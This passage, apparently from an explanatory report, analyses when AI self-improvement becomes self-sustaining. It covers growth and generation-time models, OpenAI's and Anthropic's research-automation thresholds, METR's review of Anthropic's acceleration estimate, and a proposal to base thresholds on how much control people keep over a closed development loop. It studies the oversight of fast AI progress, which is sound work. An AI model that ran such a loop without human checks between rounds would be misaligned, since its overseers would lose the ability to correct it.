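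In this model, more money or staff speeds up progress without changing R, because the company reaches both the next improvements and the harder problems sooner. This assumes the money doesn't remove a bottleneck. If the company spends it on more reviewers or test machines, it may achieve more of the potential gain, which would raise χ and therefore R.

Several companies together can also have a self-sustaining loop that none of them has alone. Suppose each gain at either of two companies leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at that company and 0.4 times as large at the other, which learns from it. Each company's own R is 0.7, but the total gains across both grow by a factor of 1.1 per cycle. Measurements from a single company could therefore miss a loop that runs through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs.

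### The time each cycle takes

Even if each gain is larger than the last, the gains may arrive slowly. In Burtsev's model, a small extra gain can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle, however much research a company does. If R is 1.5 and a cycle lasts six months, the extra gain would take at least ten months to double.

Ord argues that the usual growth equations hide this limit because they treat feedback as continuous. He calls the time it takes to go around the loop once the "generation time". If AI capability A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A², continuous feedback makes it infinite after one unit of time. If the feedback instead arrives in steps, with a generation time of one unit, A has only reached 2 by then. It continues to 6, 42 and 1,806, which is faster than any exponential growth but still finite after every step.

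For A to become infinite within a finite time, Ord shows that two conditions must both hold:

- The generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period.
- The gains from all the cycles must add up to more than any fixed limit.

Cycle lengths of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on meet the first condition because their sum never exceeds two units of time. Lengths of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit, and no gain per cycle is large enough to make up for that. If the cycles shrink fast enough, adding the same amount each time is sufficient.

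Nobody expects an AI to become infinitely capable, so growth equations that reach infinity must stop describing reality by that point. Ord's argument suggests that they may fail earlier than they appear to. For instance, the faster version of Eth and Davidson's example reaches infinity in eight months through an endless series of ever-shorter doublings, and a company would need time to train and test its models in each of them.

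Eth and Davidson discuss this objection and argue that more efficient training could also shorten the cycle. If training takes two months and becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could cut the time to about three weeks and still put ten times as much effective computing into the next model. It could also improve scaffolds and prompts without a new training run. Ord replies that generation times would eventually reach a minimum, which would end this kind of growth. His theorem still doesn't rule out self-sustaining improvement, because progress would keep speeding up if cycles had a fixed length and each gain was larger than the last. In his view, such a loop would by default grow faster than exponentially without approaching infinity in a finite time.

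A change to the scaffold can take effect within minutes, whereas a change to a leading model's training code may have to wait months for the next training run. Improving the scaffold could therefore bring the fastest feedback, as long as useful changes don't run out too soon.

### Does a system have to understand itself?

In two other proposals, the threshold depends on the structure of the self-improving system, not on the rates at which it gains ability and problems become harder. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) develops the conjecture that sustained self-improvement requires introspection, the ability of a system to simulate its own operation and use the result to choose changes. The paper starts from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves,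 while machines above it can build ones at least as complex.

The paper's proofs are about abstract programs. According to Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, a program can obtain a description of its own code. The paper uses this theorem to construct a program that simulates itself and can modify any part of itself. It also proves that no general procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether the change is an improvement. For AI development, this means that no verifier can be perfect for all changes, but a test can still be reliable for a particular purpose, such as measuring whether a program runs faster.

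The theorem covers these programs and extends to language models only by analogy. The authors have no measure of a model's complexity and can't say where the threshold lies. They think today's models show only "quasi-introspection", because there is no evidence that a model can fully access or modify its own workings. This is their assessment of how the models are built, and it doesn't follow from the theorem alone.

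Their condition applies to complete, autonomous self-improvement, so we can infer little from it about an AI company where people and test programs select the changes. A coding agent can read and edit its scaffold and its successor's training code as ordinary text. AlphaEvolve, for example, sped up Gemini's training without simulating Gemini.

### How far can a better scaffold go?

The other proposal is about whether a model with frozen weights can keep improving by rewriting its scaffold. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* proves that if every round of revision raises a quality score that has a fixed maximum, the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. An agent that starts at 40 points out of 100 can gain only 60 more, however many rounds it runs. The agent can avoid this slowdown only if the set of changes it can reach keeps growing, though that growth alone isn't enough.

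The proof is simple, but its relevance to self-improvement depends on two assumptions that the paper states but doesn't prove. One is that rewriting the scaffold can bring more changes within reach even if the weights stay the same. The other is that the weights still set a final limit. If both hold, an agent with frozen weights could improve quickly for a while but not indefinitely.

The paper's own data don't test these assumptions. When an agent revised its solutions to 55 SWE-bench Lite problems over four rounds, the gain per round shrank towards zero, but the problems still unsolved were also the hardest. In 401 real development sessions with AI agents, the amount of code changed fell from one saved version to the next. It also fell in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so the decline may not be caused by the model staying fixed.

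A fixed maximum also suits some measures better than others. No agent can solve more than 100% of a benchmark's problems, so benchmark scores must level off even if agents keep getting better. Training efficiency, which the growth equations use, can double many times before it nears a physical limit.

The paper proposes a more informative experiment, which its authors have not run. It would keep the model fixed, add one new ability at a time to the scaffold, and measure both the gain per round and the number of problems the agent can solve at least once in many attempts. If new abilities brought more problems within reach and kept the gains from shrinking, the first assumption would look plausible.

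## Which thresholds do forecasters and AI companies use?

Nobody can yet measure whether AI improvement sustains itself, so AI companies and forecasters use thresholds that are easier to observe. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of a research engineer, and Anthropic looks for a doubling in the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, asks when AI could do all of an AI company's coding. None of the main thresholds is a percentage of correct code.

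| Threshold | What it takes to reach it | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help worth a very good mid-career research engineer for every researcher | Benchmark tasks |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Tests of ability, or the measured pace |
| Anthropic, 2025 | AI can do an entry-level researcher's whole job | Benchmark tasks and a staff survey |
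| Anthropic, 2026 | Two years of progress in one, observed or expected | The measured pace, or a forecast of it |
| Automated coder | AI can replace an AI company's whole coding staff | Time horizons, extended into the future |

### OpenAI's comparison with a research engineer

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dealing with dangerous model abilities, has covered self-improvement since 2023. In the early version, OpenAI warned of gains too sudden for people to "anticipate and react", according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

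The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels. A model reaches High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is that the model is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that it brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and that this pace lasts for several months.

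Neither definition includes an error rate, but the tests do include pass rates. In 2025, OpenAI gave models its own code as it stood before an employee's change, described the change, and used hidden tests to check whether the models had made it correctly. Of the measurements behind these thresholds, this pass rate is the closest to a percentage of correct code. But OpenAI's definition doesn't specify what pass rate would make a model equivalent to an engineer, and a model with a given pass rate could save researchers a lot of time or very little, depending on how long they spend checking its code.

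In March 2026, OpenAI concluded from its test results that GPT-5.4 was below the company's High threshold. A month earlier, it had called GPT-5.3-Codex "instrumental in creating itself". Both statements can be true, because High requires much more than useful help. OpenAI's staff were using Codex for jobs such as monitoring training runs and cleaning up data, which a model can do well without replacing an engineer. A model that fails a benchmark's well-defined tasks is unlikely to match a good engineer, but one that passes them may still struggle with less clearly defined work.

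### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as an AI that could replace all the human programmers at a leading AI company, though people might still choose the experiments. According to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*, a fully self-improving AI would have to do the work of coders and of the people who develop the theory, build the computing systems, find training data and check that the finished model is safe.

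The group's model ties this milestone to METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. It extends the trend until the horizon reaches the length that an automated coder is thought to need. If the horizon is now H, the required horizon is R and the horizon doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂(R / H) months.

The requirement R is a judgement, and the forecast depends heavily on it. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours early in 2026. With a doubling time of four months, three invented requirements give very different dates:

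| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Wait from early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 3.3 | 13 months |
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.4 | 22 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.0 | 36 months |

There are good reasons to make the requirement longer or shorter. It should be longer if benchmark tasks are much tidier than a company's own work, as METR's messiness ratings suggest. Naam's estimate of about 16 minutes on OpenAI's real tasks is a fifteenth of four hours, and closing that gap would take nearly four doublings, or about 16 months. The requirement could be shorter because a company can divide a year-long project into tasks of a few days, each with its own tests, and run many agents at once, so an AI might replace the coding staff without being able to complete a year's work in one go. Nobody can yet check any of the three requirements directly,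 because METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours.

METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026 moved several forecasts, though mostly for milestones other than an automated coder. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that events may be a few months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI research doesn't reach the pace METR found until early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt called the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, put the chance of superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. A superintelligence, which outperforms people at everything, could do all of a company's coding, so anyone who holds these views should expect an automated coder at least as soon.

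According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd extrapolated the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. But the extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude already leads. If Claude took over the easiest projects first, automation will probably take longer.

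### How Anthropic ruled out its 2025 threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two thresholds for AI research in 2025. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, Anthropic would need stronger protections if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, or if it sped up AI development too much. The policy defined the second threshold as effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better software) growing as much in one year as it did in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated this to be roughly a thousandfold increase.

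At first, Anthropic could use benchmark tasks to show that a model could not replace a researcher. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule this out, although high scores did not prove that the model could do the job. Anthropic instead relied mainly on its staff's impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of employees. In a risk report that month, it concluded that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research.

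In a May 2026 review, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR objected to the survey's design and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". One answer can matter in a small survey, and even a unanimous result leaves a lot of doubt. If 15 randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't replace a researcher, up to 18% of the whole staff could still disagree (at 95% confidence).

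METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research. For example, a model might make every researcher three times as productive but still need a person to decide what to do next. An employee asked whether the model could replace a colleague would correctly answer no, even though the company's research might be moving much faster.

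METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It would probably have disagreed if Anthropic's report had been the only evidence. But by May, METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 had indicated that it could not do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field. METR recommended a bigger survey with more detailed answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that could reveal progress earlier.

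### Did Anthropic cross its own line?

By the second half of 2026, the dispute was about pace. Rodriguez describes Anthropic's threshold as the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, the company plans to monitor all of its AI development and make its AI much harder to steal. An expected doubling of pace counts as well as an observed one, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), which relays a Gizmodo report.

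In August, Anthropic said that it had not reached its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. On 5 November, METR published an estimate of roughly a doubling, based on a factor of 1.97 that it calculated from the company's private figures. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, then compared the report with Anthropic's policy and wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already (quoted by thezvi).

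The measurements alone could not settle this, because METR's estimate allows for values well above or below 2. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that the published benchmark scores show an acceleration of only about 1.4, after allowing for the size of Claude Mythos's training run. The run was much larger, he said, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. According to Rodriguez, Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part of its reasoning that Anthropic had not removed. METR had also repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, benchmarks and selections of models, and nearly every version gave a factor of about 2.

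It also matters whether the threshold covers the whole acceleration or only the part that AI causes. On METR's figures, AI's part is a factor of about 1.74, which would be below the threshold. The reference period could matter just as much. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace up to October 2025, whereas the 2025 policy used 2018 to 2024. If progress in METR's reference period was already 1.5 times as fast as in those earlier years, doubling it would mean three times the 2018 to 2024 pace.

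On 2 November, Anthropic warned investors in documents for its stock-market listing that it might be approaching the threshold. In an updated version on 10 November, it said that the threshold should be treated as reached, Playtech reports. Anthropic based this on the current pace and on what it expected from its next models, according to Rodriguez. Because expected acceleration counts, the company could reach this conclusion without deciding whether the current factor was 1.9 or 2.1. The change supports Cotra's reading in practice, but it doesn't confirm that the pace had already doubled in August or mean that Claude can improve itself without people. Playtech notes that there is no evidence of such a system at Anthropic.

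The filing said only that Anthropic was evaluating the implications, so its next steps are less clear. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish had said on 5 November that the company's forthcoming analysis of its pace would also cover new safety and security measures and where the company stood against its policy.

In the newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company. The commitments that matter most, in thezvi's view, are the regular risk reports, a published safety roadmap, and the power of senior executives and the board to block big advances. Crossing the threshold therefore obliges Anthropic to respond, but it doesn't automatically stop any training run.

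### Early warnings and late measurements

One advantage of capability thresholds is that a company can test a model before many of its staff have used it. If the test is good, the company can tighten security before the model changes the pace of research. But such a test can miss a speedup, as Anthropic's experience shows. The company's progress roughly doubled while AI was still mostly assisting researchers, so models could have kept failing a test of whether AI can fully replace them.

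An AI model can also meet a capability threshold without speeding up AI development. For example, an automated coder might write all of a company's programs while the company still has to wait for chips to run its experiments.

Measuring the acceleration avoids these mistakes because it captures the effect, whatever the cause. The disadvantage is delay, since a single strong model could be a lucky result and researchers need several to recognise a new trend. If a company finishes a model every two months and researchers need four, they wait eight months, and at double speed the company makes 16 months' worth of progress in that time. The delay is a bigger problem for OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical, because at five times the 2024 pace, a three-month wait would bring 15 months' worth of progress.

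Anthropic includes expected acceleration in order to reduce this delay, but this works only if the forecasts are good. A few months before METR's report, even Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive forecast made such a speed-up look very unlikely, so a company that relied on that forecast would have prepared too late.

An acceleration factor can also miss progress that the chosen tests don't capture. METR notes that progress on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much, even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, according to Rodriguez. A company needs both kinds of threshold. It can use capability tests and the share of research that AI leads as early warnings, then use the measured pace to check whether those warnings were right. Waiting for the measurement before improving security would be risky, because the security work also takes time.

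Neither kind of threshold measures how much control people still have over the process. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a security policy nonprofit, proposes drawing the line based on that control. Jackson separates routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. One company might have a model suggest changes to the training code that an engineer approves one by one. Another might let the same model choose the changes, start the training run and put the resulting model to work on the next round, with nobody checking in between. The second arrangement is much closer to a closed loop, even if both companies progress at the same speed and the model makes as many mistakes at each.

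A threshold based on who makes decisions, such as whether to approve a training run, could warn a company before it gives up control, since managers know who makes these decisions without having to measure anything. But the company would also need to measure the pace of progress, because progress can speed up while people keep control.
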